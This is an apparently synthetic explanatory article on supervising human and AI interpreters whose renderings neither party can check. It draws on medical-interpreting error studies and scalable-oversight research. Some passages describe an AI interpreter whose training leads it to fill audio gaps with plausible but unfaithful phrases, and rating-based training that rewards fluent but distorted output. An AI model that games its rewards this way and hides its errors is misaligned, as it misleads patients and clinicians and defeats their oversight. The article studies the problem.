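# Overseeing an interpreter or AI intermediary whose output neither party can check

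## Why neither party can check an interpreter

People who do not share a language depend on interpreters in hospitals, courts and immigration offices. They mostly take the interpretation on trust, since anyone able to check it would have little need of an interpreter. Software now does some of this work. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Monash Health, an Australian hospital network, was trialling a real-time AI translation tool in its hospitals and clinics, starting with ten languages. In that network, 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home.

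AI safety researchers study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge for themselves, a problem they call scalable oversight. An AI interpreter is an everyday example. An interpreter, human or machine, is an intermediary that carries messages between two parties who cannot communicate directly. Those parties are its principals, which means that it works for them and they rely on its output. A rendering is the interpreter's version, in the second language, of what a speaker said.

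### Who sees what

A doctor who speaks only English is talking with a patient who speaks only Vietnamese through an AI interpreter on a phone. The doctor says, "Take one pill twice a day, and stop if you get a rash." The phone plays a Vietnamese sentence. The patient answers in Vietnamese, and the phone plays an English sentence. This exchange produces two originals and two translations, and the doctor, the patient and the interpreter have very different access to them.

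| | Doctor's English | Vietnamese rendering | Patient's Vietnamese | English rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Understands it and knows the intent behind it | Hears only sound | Hears only sound | Understands it |
| Patient | Hears only sound | Understands it | Understands it and knows the intent behind it | Hears only sound |
| AI interpreter | Receives it | Produces it | Receives it | Produces it |

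To check a translation, someone has to compare it with the original and understand both. Only the interpreter can do this, because the doctor and the patient each understand only one of the two versions. The doctor and patient would have to talk to each other to combine what they know, and they can only do that through the interpreter whose work they need to check.

The table simplifies real consultations, in which many people know a little of the other language. *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022) reports interviews with 20 US clinicians about how they work across language barriers. Of these, 19 had used Google Translate to look up particular words in a language they partly knew. One obstetrician understood enough Spanish to correct her interpreters during visits, which left her uneasy about every language she did not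 understand, because "I don't know what the patients are being told."

### What each party has to go on

The doctor and patient do have some evidence. The doctor knows what she meant and can watch what happens next. The same obstetrician described two signs she relies on. If she gives bad news and the patient's face does not change, she wonders whether the patient received it. If she says one short sentence and the interpreter talks for two minutes, she concludes that the patient heard much more than she said. Other clinicians use "teach-back", asking the patient to explain the plan in their own words, and one asks the interpreter to repeat back what the patient has just heard. The patient has less evidence, but can notice whether the doctor's questions follow from the last answer and whether the advice fits the complaint.

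These clues expose gross failures but are much less useful for detecting small ones. Suppose the interpreter leaves the warning about the rash out of the Vietnamese. The patient hears what sounds like a complete instruction, nods, and truthfully says she understands it. Her reply makes sense in English, and neither the length nor the mood of the exchange is odd. Teach-back might expose the gap if the doctor listens for the warning, but the patient's explanation reaches the doctor through the same interpreter.

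When something looks wrong, the parties can seldom tell where the fault lies. A long interpretation may contain a helpful explanation of a medical term, or a private conversation. Clinicians told Mehandru and colleagues that some patients say yes to everything a doctor tells them, in any language. They also said that when a patient has plainly misunderstood, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a mistranslation or the patient's unfamiliarity with the medical vocabulary.

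The listener also cannot judge a rendering's accuracy by how natural it sounds. Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is whether a text reads naturally, from adequacy, which is whether it preserves the meaning of the original. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) points out that a reader can judge fluency largely from the output alone but needs the original as well to judge adequacy. A fluent sentence may omit something, reverse who did what to whom, or settle a question that the speaker left open. The paper gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," which does not specify whose proposal it was. A rendering that makes it Mohan's will sound normal, and the listener will have no reason to suspect that anyone made a choice.

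People who cannot assess whether a translation conveys the right meaning judge it by its fluency. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that awkward wording lowers users' trust more than errors of meaning do, even though errors of meaning can mislead them more. Clumsy wording in machine translation at least warned users that something might be wrong, but current language models write smoothly whether or not they have the meaning right. Users who know only one language may miss even visible errors. In an experiment reported in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), museum visitors who knew no Spanish detected none of the kinds of error they were shown.

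### Interpreters, translators and relatives

In professional usage, interpreting is spoken and translation is written. US health care rules define the two separately but hold both to the same standard. Under *§ 92.4 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a qualified interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages, follow interpreters' ethics, including confidentiality, and be able to work impartially and "without changes, omissions, or additions", while preserving the tone and emotional level of the original. The regulation defines machine translation separately, as automated, text-based translation without help or review from a qualified human translator.

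Written translation is easier to check than speech because a second person can read a discharge leaflet the next day. According to *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary of US health department guidance by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, a hospital that uses machine translation for critical documents must have a qualified human translator review them as soon as practicable. By the time anyone could review spoken interpretation, the patient has already consented to the operation or gone home with the pills. An AI interpreter can at least record both sides for later review, but that review still comes after the conversation.

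An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person pressed into the job, typically a relative or a bilingual member of staff. Under the same guidance, an employee's own statement that he speaks the language is not enough to show competence. Separately, the hospital should generally ask for someone else if the interpreter and patient know each other. One case from the clinicians' interviews involved a Russian-speaking woman who learned during pregnancy that she had HIV and wanted nobody in her family except her husband to know. She declined an interpreter, and her doctor could not explain the antiretroviral drugs she was giving her during the delivery. A sister-in-law interpreting at the bedside would have learned of the diagnosis.

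### Mistakes, kindnesses and distortions

An interpreter might leave out the warning about the rash by honest mistake, because he misheard or forgot the end of the doctor's sentence. Another might make a well-meant alteration, dropping the warning on purpose because he thinks the patient is frightened enough already and will not take the pills if she hears about side effects. A third might know that he missed the end of the sentence and carry on because asking the doctor to repeat it would make him look incompetent, which is a distortion that serves the intermediary.

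The borders blur in practice. A son who conceals his mother's diagnosis may be sparing her, or sparing himself, and may not know which.

An AI system can produce self-serving distortions without vanity or planning. If training rewarded conversations that flow, a model that fills gaps in the audio with plausible phrases will have scored better than one that stops to ask, and it will keep filling gaps. "Serving the intermediary" then means only that departing from what the speaker said improves the system's score, or whatever else its training favoured.

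Neither principal can tell the three cases apart, because in each one the warning is gone and the conversation continues. But they call for different responses. Practice and testing reduce honest mistakes. Well-meant alterations need a policy, because some of them help, such as explaining a word the patient has never met, and somebody has to decide which ones to allow and who must be told about them. Self-serving distortion undermines any check that depends on the intermediary's cooperation. For example, a clinician who asks her interpreter to repeat back what he said will often discover that he misheard, but not that he is covering something up.

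### When judging is no easier than producing

Scalable oversight has several definitions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant the supervision of systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) emphasizes accurate supervision during training, for tasks too complex for humans to verify directly. All three definitions involve an overseer who cannot reliably judge the result unaided. The doctor fits that description even though she far outperforms a translation system at most of her job, because she lacks the one skill she needs to check its translations.

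Developers shape much of a modern model's behaviour through human ratings. People score or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and training then adjusts the first model until its answers score well. Ajeya Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* describes an experiment in which a model trained this way wrote better summaries of Reddit posts than the posters themselves. When the researchers optimised too hard for the predicted scores, however, the summaries became repetitive and offensive. Training makes the model better at earning high scores, which are only as reliable as the raters' judgement.

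In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), the alignment researcher Jan Leike said he expected training from ratings to start failing on tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably. He proposed using AI to help with the evaluation, on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and a programmer who would not have found a bug can confirm it once someone points to the line. Leike acknowledged exceptions, such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

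A rater who speaks only one language can't reliably check an interpreter either. If she speaks only English, she can't judge between two Vietnamese renderings of the doctor's sentence. She can choose between two English renderings of what the patient said, but she will choose on fluency and plausibility. If the patient described her pain in a strange way that would have alerted a doctor, the rater is likely to prefer the version that turns it into an ordinary stomach ache. Training an AI interpreter on such ratings could make it less accurate and its errors harder to notice.

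Leike's remedy is also much less effective here. When an AI critic points to a bug, the programmer can run the code. But when a critic reports that a Vietnamese phrase means "twice a week" and the doctor said "twice a day", the English speaker must either believe the critic or find a dictionary, and a dictionary is little help with a whole sentence. Judging whether a translation preserves the meaning requires understanding both languages, which is most of what translating requires. Leike's principle still holds for people who understand both, so a bilingual nurse would spot the missing rash in seconds.

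Paying for good work does not solve this problem. *Alignment as Translation* imagines paying Korean speakers whenever they translate an English text correctly, and observes that the payer would still need a way to tell which translations are correct.

### What a bilingual person is worth

Interpreting differs from many other problems in scalable oversight because most languages have bilingual speakers. Ground truth, the correct answer against which to score a system's output, is therefore available for a fee, usually as the judgement of qualified bilingual reviewers. When an interpreter relays a doctor's instructions to a patient, selecting the right judge solves most of the problem. For the automation of AI safety research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) expects that even carefully selected and trained judges with better tools will fall short on research tasks, because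 human judgement is fundamentally limited.

Interpreters can be slow to use and hard to find. Nurses, doctors and midwives told Mehandru and colleagues about visits that take twice as long with an interpreter, a fifteen-minute telephone wait at six in the morning for a rarer language, and a clinic that found nobody who spoke Marshallese and resorted to mime. No hospital can put a second bilingual person in every room to check the first. Bilingual judgement is also imperfect, since two competent reviewers may translate the sentence about Ravi and Mohan differently without either being wrong. And there may be no bilingual person at all, as in Paul Christiano's thought experiment about a model trained on Klingon text, in *unsupervised translation as a safety problem*.

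Still, a researcher can hire enough bilingual people to test whether an oversight method works. Cotra's essay proposes training a model with feedback from people fluent in English and French, then seeing whether people who know only one of the languages, with at most a dictionary, can find a process that does as well. Leike noted that such designs are limited by their need for trustworthy experts, which translation has. Such tests are still needed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings, but no documented case of a frontier AI company using these protocols in production.

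### Other intermediaries

People who share a language can end up in a similar position. Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, put a chatbot called Spritz into the group chats of four student teams. Each team had a technical, a business and a design member, who had to agree on how to divide ten points of resources. When Spritz detected a tension it questioned the members privately, then posted an anonymised synthesis for the whole team. Nobody saw the others' private messages, so each member could compare the synthesis only with his or her own. The researchers warn that such a synthesis may simplify or misframe a position, and they recommend letting members review it before it goes out. (They analysed a workshop held afterwards and left the chats alone, so the study gives no rate of misframing.)

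That safeguard works because the students, unlike the Vietnamese patient, can read what the chatbot says on their behalf. It weakens as the two specialisms become less alike. An engineer can approve every word of a plain-language account of a risk without knowing how an accountant will understand it. In a negotiation, the obstacle is secrecy. If two companies bargain through an AI system that holds both sides' private limits, the equivalent of a bilingual reviewer is someone allowed to read both files, and both companies may refuse to give anyone that access.

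## What counts as an interpreting error, and how its harm is graded

Medical researchers have recorded human interpreters, mostly in American clinics and mostly in Spanish, and had bilingual reviewers check the conversations line by line. Anyone assessing an AI interpreter will want to compare it with the figures from these studies, which depend heavily on how the reviewers define an error and judge its harm.

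### From a recording to a count

Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015), in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, describe the method in detail. They recorded 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to an internal medicine clinic at a public hospital in Northern California in 2005. A professional interpreter worked by video in 22 visits and in person in five. The other five visits relied on ad hoc interpreters, who were four adult children of patients and a nurse with no interpreter training.

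1. The researchers transcribe everything that anyone said, in either language.
2. They divide the transcript into units. Here a unit was a stretch of continuous speech, which ended when the speaker paused after a statement or somebody else began. Some units were a single phrase and others ran to several paragraphs.
3. Bilingual reviewers compare each unit with its rendering and mark the departures. Two behavioural scientists did this separately, without knowing which kind of interpreter had worked on the visit (though a daughter who calls the patient "Mum" would give herself away).
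4. They sort the departures into types. If one unit contained several errors, they recorded only the one that strayed furthest from the speaker's meaning.
5. Reviewers with clinical training judge what each error could have done to the patient's care. Two bilingual internists had this job.
6. The reviewers compare their answers, go back to the tape where they need to, and discuss each disagreement until they settle it.

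The number of errors depends on the unit used to count them. If a patient gives a long answer and the interpreter drops three separate facts from it, this method records one error, while a reviewer who counts every departure records three.

It also matters whether a study counts correct renderings, because thirty errors in a visit could come from fifty utterances or from five hundred. *A new method for evaluating the quality of medical interpretation* (2004) scored 13 paediatric visits by dividing the transcripts into segments of continuous speech in one language. Nápoles and colleagues drew on that work and added a code for accurate interpretation, so they could report the fraction of interpreting that was wrong.

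### Types of error

Most studies sort errors into five types. Nápoles and colleagues added a sixth, answering for a speaker, because it kept appearing in their transcripts. The examples below come from those transcripts.

| Type | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out something the speaker said | The doctor says there is no infection and everything else looks good, then asks about the patient's facial surgery. The patient hears only about the surgery. |
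| Addition | Puts in something nobody said | The patient says he can't hear well and that his ears are more blocked on some days than others. The interpreter tells the doctor he is deaf. |
| Substitution | Replaces what was said with something that means something else | The patient says she was given a medicine. The doctor hears that her medicine was changed. |
| Editorialising | Adds a personal opinion | The patient says she has never seen an eye doctor. The interpreter passes this on and remarks that it makes no sense for someone with diabetes. |
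| False fluency | Uses a wrong or invented word | A blood pressure of 100 over 60 becomes, in Spanish, 100 over 610, "and it is normal". |
| Answering for a speaker | Answers a question instead of passing it on | The doctor asks how often the chest pain comes. The interpreter replies without asking the patient. |

False fluency is named for people who carry on as though they knew a word. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* gives the example of someone who calls an ear an "ear-o" instead of an *oreja*. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a 2023 review, describes a study in which clinicians often made this kind of error in visits that had a hospital interpreter. Sometimes the interpreter was out of the room, and sometimes they let the mistake stand. A total labelled "interpreter errors"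 may therefore include clinicians' errors that the interpreter only failed to correct.

The types of error overlap. Calling the man "deaf" also left out the detail that his hearing varied from day to day, so a reviewer could classify the same sentence as an addition, a substitution or an omission. The types also describe the words, not the motive, so a reviewer could record an honest mistake, a kindness and a cover-up as the same omission.

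Stopping to ask for clarification does not count as an error. One interpreter, relaying the dose of a cough medicine, began to say two teaspoons twice a day, then stopped to check whether it was two times or four. Nápoles and colleagues classed such questions with accurate interpretation. The questions made up 11% of all units, and professional interpreters asked them somewhat more often than ad hoc interpreters did.

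### Grading the harm

Glenn Flores, a paediatrician who led two of the main studies, classified each error as either having potential clinical consequence or not. An error has potential clinical consequence if reviewers judge that it could change diagnosis, treatment or the patient's understanding, whether or not harm followed.

Nápoles and colleagues graded errors on four levels: clinically insignificant, mildly significant, moderately significant and highly significant. They took the scale from earlier work by Gany and colleagues but dropped its fifth level, for potentially life-threatening errors, because they found none.

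Two examples show how the reviewers graded errors. In one, a patient said that he was short of breath and that his chest did not hurt, but the interpreter told the doctor that he had chest pain. The reviewers rated this error moderately significant. In the other, a doctor said that a patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four hours. The reviewers rated this error highly significant because the patient could take six grams of acetaminophen (paracetamol) a day instead of the four grams the doctor's instruction allowed.

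Other doctors could reasonably have reversed the ranking of these two, because a false report of chest pain can lead doctors to look for heart disease. KFF Health News describes a Russian speaker in New York State who came to an emergency department saying a word that sounded like "angina". The staff ran thousands of dollars' worth of tests for a heart attack before learning that he had a sore throat.

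Some types of error are more likely to be serious than others. In the Nápoles recordings, 13% of substitutions were rated moderately or highly significant, compared with 6% of omissions. A listener who hears a false statement may act on it, whereas much of what interpreters leave out is repetition and pleasantries. But omissions were about five times as common as substitutions, so they account for an estimated 34 of the 62 errors in the top two levels, more than all the other types combined.

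### What the main studies found

In *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (2003), Flores, Laws and colleagues analysed 13 visits between Spanish-speaking families and English-speaking clinicians. They found 396 interpreting errors, an average of 31 per visit, and judged that 63% had potential clinical consequences. The share was 77% for errors by ad hoc interpreters and 53% for errors by hospital interpreters.

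The errors included leaving out questions about drug allergies and omitting the dose, frequency and duration of antibiotics. One interpreter told a mother to spread hydrocortisone cream over her child's whole body when the doctor had meant only the rash on the face. Another told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into her child's ears. One of the ad hoc interpreters was a patient's 11-year-old sibling. A later commentary, *Language Barrier* (Flores, 2006), reports that this child made 58 errors, 84% of which had potential consequences.

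Flores, Abreu and colleagues recorded 57 visits to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts for *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (2012). Twenty visits had professional interpreters, 27 had ad hoc interpreters, and 10 had no interpreter, so clinicians and families relied on what they knew of each other's language. Reviewers found 1,884 errors, of which 18% had potential clinical consequences. The share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter.

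The sharpest contrast was among the professionals. Those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, of which 2% were potentially consequential. Those with less training made a median of 33 errors, of which 12% were potentially consequential. Years of experience had no significant association with the number of errors or their consequences. This may be because neither listener can correct an interpreter who gets a word wrong, so she seldom finds out and can repeat the mistake for years. The researchers did not assign anyone to longer training, however, so people who sought out 100 hours of it may have been better interpreters to begin with.

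In the study by Nápoles and colleagues, 30% of all units contained an error. The figure was 54% for ad hoc interpreters, 25% for professionals in the room and 23% for professionals on video, so video seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all. All the professionals had taken a 40-hour course and passed a proficiency exam. The ad hoc interpreters left out twice as much as the professionals, and they answered for the patient or doctor in 16% of units, compared with 1% for the professionals.

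Clinicians and patients mostly failed to notice this difference. After each visit, clinicians rated the interpreting out of five. They gave ad hoc interpreters an average of 3.5 and in-person professionals 3.1, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The doctors who later read the transcripts gave ad hoc interpreters 1.6 for conveying what clinicians had said, compared with 3.2 for professionals on video. Patients rated the video interpreters highest, but gave ad hoc interpreters and in-person professionals the same 3.4. A hospital that judges its interpreters by satisfaction surveys would learn very little about their accuracy.

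### Fewer errors or less harm

Most of these results are shares of errors, and such shares can be misleading. Suppose three interpreters relay the same instructions to the mother of a child with an ear infection.

Interpreter A makes two errors. She says the antibiotic goes in the ear and skips the question about allergies. Interpreter B makes ten. He drops a greeting, several reassurances and some repetition, and gets the date of the follow-up appointment wrong. Interpreter C makes both of A's errors and eighteen trivial ones.

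| | Errors | Errors of potential consequence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter A | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Interpreter B | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Interpreter C | 20 | 2 | 10% |

By number of errors, A is the best of the three, although she has just told a mother to pour medicine into her child's ear. By share, B and C are equally good, yet C has told the mother the same thing. Interpreter C looks better than A on this measure only because he made eighteen more mistakes. The last thing a parent should care about is the share. What matters to her is how many dangerous errors occur in the visit and how dangerous they are:

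potential harm per visit = errors per visit × share that are consequential × average harm of a consequential error

The first two terms can be roughly calculated from the figures Nápoles and colleagues published, counting only errors rated moderately or highly significant.

| | Visits | Errors per visit | Share moderately or highly significant | Such errors per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional in the room | 5 | 26 | 3% | 0.8 |
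| Professional on video | 22 | 19 | 7% | 1.3 |
| Ad hoc | 5 | 64 | 8% | 5.1 |

The shares for video and ad hoc interpreters are almost the same, but a patient with an ad hoc interpreter faced about four times as many serious errors, partly because the ad hoc visits had more talk to interpret. Per hundred units of speech, the ad hoc interpreters still made between two and three times as many serious errors as the video interpreters. But there were only five ad hoc visits, so one very bad interpreter could account for most of this difference.

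The paper's statistics do not support its conclusion that a serious error was significantly less likely with a professional in the room than with an ad hoc interpreter. The adjusted odds ratio is printed as −0.06, but an odds ratio cannot be negative. If the figure is a logarithm, as seems likely, the odds ratio is 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 2.5, which is compatible with either group doing better. The finding that ad hoc interpreters make more errors when all grades are combined is much firmer.

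The same arithmetic makes the effect of training in the 2012 study look larger. If the medians are counts per visit, the better-trained professionals made roughly one consequential error every four visits, and the others made about four per visit. That would be about a sixteenfold difference, compared with the sixfold difference between the shares alone (2% and 12%).

Some researchers report the rate of serious errors directly. According to a summary from IMIA, an association of medical interpreters, Gany and colleagues compared remote simultaneous interpreting, in which an interpreter elsewhere speaks into the parties' headphones while they are still talking, with several other methods. The other methods had 12 times the rate of potential errors of at least moderate significance. Encounters using the simultaneous method were also shorter, averaging 12.7 minutes, compared with 18.2 for the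 next fastest method.

No formula settles how to weigh one grave error against many small ones. Nápoles and colleagues report a mean severity of 1.67 on their scale from one to four, but taking a mean gives the step from "insignificant" to "mild" the same weight as the step from "moderate" to "high", and few patients would consider those steps equal. Anyone comparing two interpreters would do better to report the number of errors at each level and look closely at the most severe ones.

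### Reviewers set the threshold

The share of errors that reviewers call consequential varies widely between studies. Two studies with the same lead author put it at 63% in 2003 and 18% in 2012. For professional interpreters it fell from 53% to 12%, and it is hard to believe that they improved that much in nine years. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study in an emergency department, found that about half of errors were consequential. It attributes the disagreement to differences in the kinds of ad hoc interpreter studied. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the fall among professionals.

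Differences between the clinics probably matter, and so does how strictly reviewers count and grade errors. A strict enough reviewer could judge almost any omission to affect a patient's understanding. One who reads quickly and marks only the glaring errors will report fewer errors, but a larger share of serious ones. The comparisons within each study are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves, since the same reviewers applied the same standard to both groups. If 10% of an AI interpreter's errors are consequential, that does not show it did better than the professionals of 2012 unless the same people reviewed both using the same rules.

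Settling disagreements by discussion also has a drawback, because the single figure it produces hides how often the reviewers disagreed at first. If two internists reading the same transcript often assign the same error different levels of harm, a small difference between interpreters may mean nothing. Readers need the original rate of agreement to judge whether the difference is meaningful.

The samples are small and similar. The three main studies cover 102 visits in total, all in Spanish, and two of the three took place in paediatrics. Nápoles and colleagues did not record which interpreter worked on which visit, so they could not tell whether a few weak interpreters produced many of the errors. Patients were not assigned to interpreters at random, because the clinic staff thought it would be unethical to assign anyone to an ad hoc interpreter.

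### What the categories miss

Interpreting between Hmong and English can involve losses that a list of wrong words captures poorly. In *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians*, Ta, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 27 consultations in Wisconsin, with four interpreters. The patients often described pain by telling a story, such as getting up at night to massage a sore back. They drew out syllables, raised their voices and repeated words to convey how bad the pain was. Interpreters summarised the stories, left parts out and often failed to convey what patients had expressed through their voices. The clinician might learn where the pain was but not how much it frightened the patient. A plain transcript would also omit these vocal cues, so the researchers used a notation that marks loudness and drawn-out sounds.

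Ta and colleagues also had to decide who should judge what counts as an error. Conversation analysts, who study how talk works turn by turn, usually treat something as a problem only if the speakers notice it and try to repair it. The researchers dropped that rule because people who speak through an interpreter are unlikely to notice errors. They relied instead on their own knowledge of Hmong, which three of the four had grown up with.

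An interpreter can also render everything correctly into the wrong language. *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication* (Van Kempen, 2007) describes Rita Quintero, a Tarahumara woman from Mexico who spent 12 years in a psychiatric hospital after authorities in Kansas committed her. Staff sometimes brought in Spanish interpreters to explain her treatment, but she spoke Ramuri and understood little Spanish. A reviewer who checked the English against the Spanish might have found no errors.

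Other departures are harmless or even helpful. If the doctor says "go down to the lab" and the interpreter adds that it is on the second floor, a strict reviewer has to mark that as an addition. Interpreters' professional rules allow some departures of this kind, and a fair count would separate them from the harmful ones.

Whether an interpreter's change helps depends on the original sentence's purpose. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, a study of dementia assessments with interpreters, gives an example between Swedish and Arabic. A clinician reading from a questionnaire on anxiety and depression asked whether the patient had lost interest in her looks. The interpreter instead stated that the patient no longer cared about her looks, and the patient said no. The change might not matter in ordinary conversation, but the exact wording of an assessment question is part of the measuring instrument,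 and the clinician recorded an answer to a question the patient never heard. The researchers observed that such changes could sometimes improve communication while still distorting the assessment.

### Harm that happened

All these grades are judgements about what an error could have done. Researchers have mostly used hospital records, without recordings, to study whether patients were actually harmed.

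Some of that work measures the effect of the language barrier itself. Nápoles and colleagues cite a study of six hospitals in which adverse events among patients with limited English were more likely to involve physical harm, and more likely to result from communication errors, than those among English speakers. In his 2006 commentary, Flores cites another study, in which hospitalized Spanish-speaking children whose families had asked for an interpreter had more than twice the odds of a serious medical event as those whose families had not. Asking for an interpreter suggests that the family speaks little English, but it doesn't show whether an interpreter came or how well they interpreted.

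Other studies compare patients who had professional interpreters with patients who did not. Juckett and Unger (2014), in *Appropriate Use of Medical Interpreters*, a guide for family doctors, cite work by Lindholm and colleagues that linked trained interpreters to shorter hospital stays and fewer readmissions within 30 days. But hospitals and doctors choose when to call an interpreter, which can bias these comparisons. Doctors who call one may also give better care in other ways, which would make interpreters look more effective than they are. Or doctors may save interpreters for their sickest patients, who stay longer anyway, which would make interpreters look less effective. López, Rodriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Use of interpreters by physicians for hospitalized limited english proficient patients*, used a design open to both biases. They reviewed the records of patients admitted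 to one academic hospital, grouped those with limited English by which staff had used an interpreter, and compared their length of stay, emergency visits and readmissions.

None of these studies connects a particular error in a recorded conversation to what later happened to that patient. Doing so would take far more recordings than anyone has reviewed. If one serious error in a hundred led to an injury, we would expect fewer than one injury from the 62 serious errors in the Nápoles recordings.

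Individual cases do link interpreting errors to harm, though they are rarely as simple as the versions usually told. Flores describes the case of a two-year-old girl with a broken collarbone. A resident took the Spanish phrase *se pegó* to mean that someone had hit her, but the speaker meant that she had hit herself when she fell off her tricycle. The authorities took the girl and her sibling into protective custody for 48 hours.

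The best-known case involves the word *intoxicado*. In Van Kempen's account, an unconscious 18-year-old arrived at an emergency department where nobody spoke Spanish. His mother and girlfriend said he was *intoxicado*, meaning nauseated, but the staff heard "intoxicated". They treated him for a drug overdose for nearly three days and missed the blood clots in his brain. He was left quadriplegic, and a malpractice suit ended in a $71 million settlement. Juckett and Unger attribute the mistake to "office staff". *Mistranslation Monday* repeats a version that Flores published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the young man himself says the word to his girlfriend and the paramedics misunderstand it.

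Gail Price-Wise, who runs a centre for cultural competence, wrote a book about the case. The patient, Willie Ramirez, developed a severe headache in Florida on 22 January 1980. According to Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), which draws on her research, he had eaten at a new hamburger restaurant that day, and his family blamed the food. In Cuban Spanish, *intoxicado* can describe someone who is ill from anything he ate or drank. Ramirez's mother told Price-Wise that she had said it was the hamburger, and that there had been no alcohol or drugs.

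According to Paradigm Education's summary of the book, the emergency doctor spoke no Spanish and questioned Ramirez's mother through two informal interpreters. One was her friend, whose English was poor, and the other was the friend's daughter, who was Ramirez's girlfriend. The doctor had trouble following but thought he had the gist, which was that Ramirez had quarrelled with his girlfriend and that his mother believed he was intoxicated.

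*Intoxicado* (Zhang, 2017) quotes Price-Wise's account, which adds that the physical examination had also pointed to an overdose at first. The mistranslation matched what the doctor saw, so it gave him no reason for doubt. Ramirez went to intensive care with a diagnosis of "probable intentional drug overdose", and nobody called a neurologist for two days while the bleeding in his brain continued. His lawyers argued that he could have walked out of the hospital if a neurosurgeon had seen him sooner.

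The popular versions also leave out the doctor who covered intensive care. He spoke fluent Spanish, but he came from Bolivia, where the Cuban sense of the word was apparently unknown. He later told Price-Wise that a brain haemorrhage was not the first thing he thought of when he saw a young Hispanic man in a coma.

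## Testing an AI interpreter and deciding where it may be used

A hospital considering an AI interpreter needs to know how often it makes dangerous errors in the languages its patients speak, and whether those patients would be better or worse off than with the help they get now. Two comparisons published in 2026 had seemingly opposite results, but they tested different systems on different kinds of speech, mostly in different languages, and measured different things. In one, Google Translate got a third of doctors' statements wrong in ways that mattered clinically. In the other, a Texas university's own app conveyed meaning almost as well as certified interpreters.

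### Designing the test

The test speech should come from real consultations. Doctors hesitate, restart their sentences and say things like "it could be ah a cyst", and a system that handles a clean script well may not handle this. The recordings also need to cover both directions. Most published tests cover only translation from English into the patient's language, but the patient's symptoms reach the doctor through translation into English. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) cites a systematic review which found that AI tools are much less accurate in that direction, particularly from non-European languages.

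Each language needs its own test result, because a system can score well on average and still be useless in one language. Interpreter bookings show which languages to test, but they don't include patients for whom nobody ever found an interpreter.

The hospital also has to decide what to compare the system with. If the AI would replace a professional interpreter, the hospital should compare it with one. If it would replace a patient's daughter, or nobody at all, a comparison with professionals doesn't show whether patients would gain. Any person in the comparison should interpret the same recordings as the machine.

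Bilingual raters and then clinicians can score the renderings, as they do for human interpreters, without knowing which came from the machine. A synthetic voice would reveal this, so the raters should score transcripts for accuracy first and judge the voice separately.

The test has to be large enough to catch rare errors. If a system makes no dangerous errors in *n* utterances, its true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The exact limit is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is 19% for 14 utterances. To show a rate below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 utterances without a dangerous error in each language.

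### Google Translate against qualified interpreters

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages of doctors' speech, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of outpatient visits. An investigator read them aloud to Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone, while qualified interpreters worked from the original recordings. The abstract of the March preprint, *There's not an APP for That* (2026), mentions seven languages, but its methods and results list only six, as does the version published in August.

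Professional translators who had not seen the original English translated each version back into English. Two researchers looked for discrepancies, and a clinician decided which discrepancies mattered. The clinician counted one version as clinically wrong because it changed "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" into "If you don't have a headache every morning", but accepted another that changed a cyst into a swelling.

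| Language | App: clinically wrong passages, out of 14 | Interpreter: clinically wrong passages, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese, which the researchers classed as common languages, and 42.9% in the other four languages. These rates are per passage, and a doctor who speaks 800 words during a visit produces about ten passages. Over such a visit, the app would make one or two clinically important errors in Spanish and five or six in Burmese.

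Chance can't explain the overall gap. The researchers used a test based only on the passages where the app and the interpreter differed, and its published value (24.00) is possible only if the app did worse on all of them. So whenever an interpreter made a clinically important error, the app also made one on the same passage.

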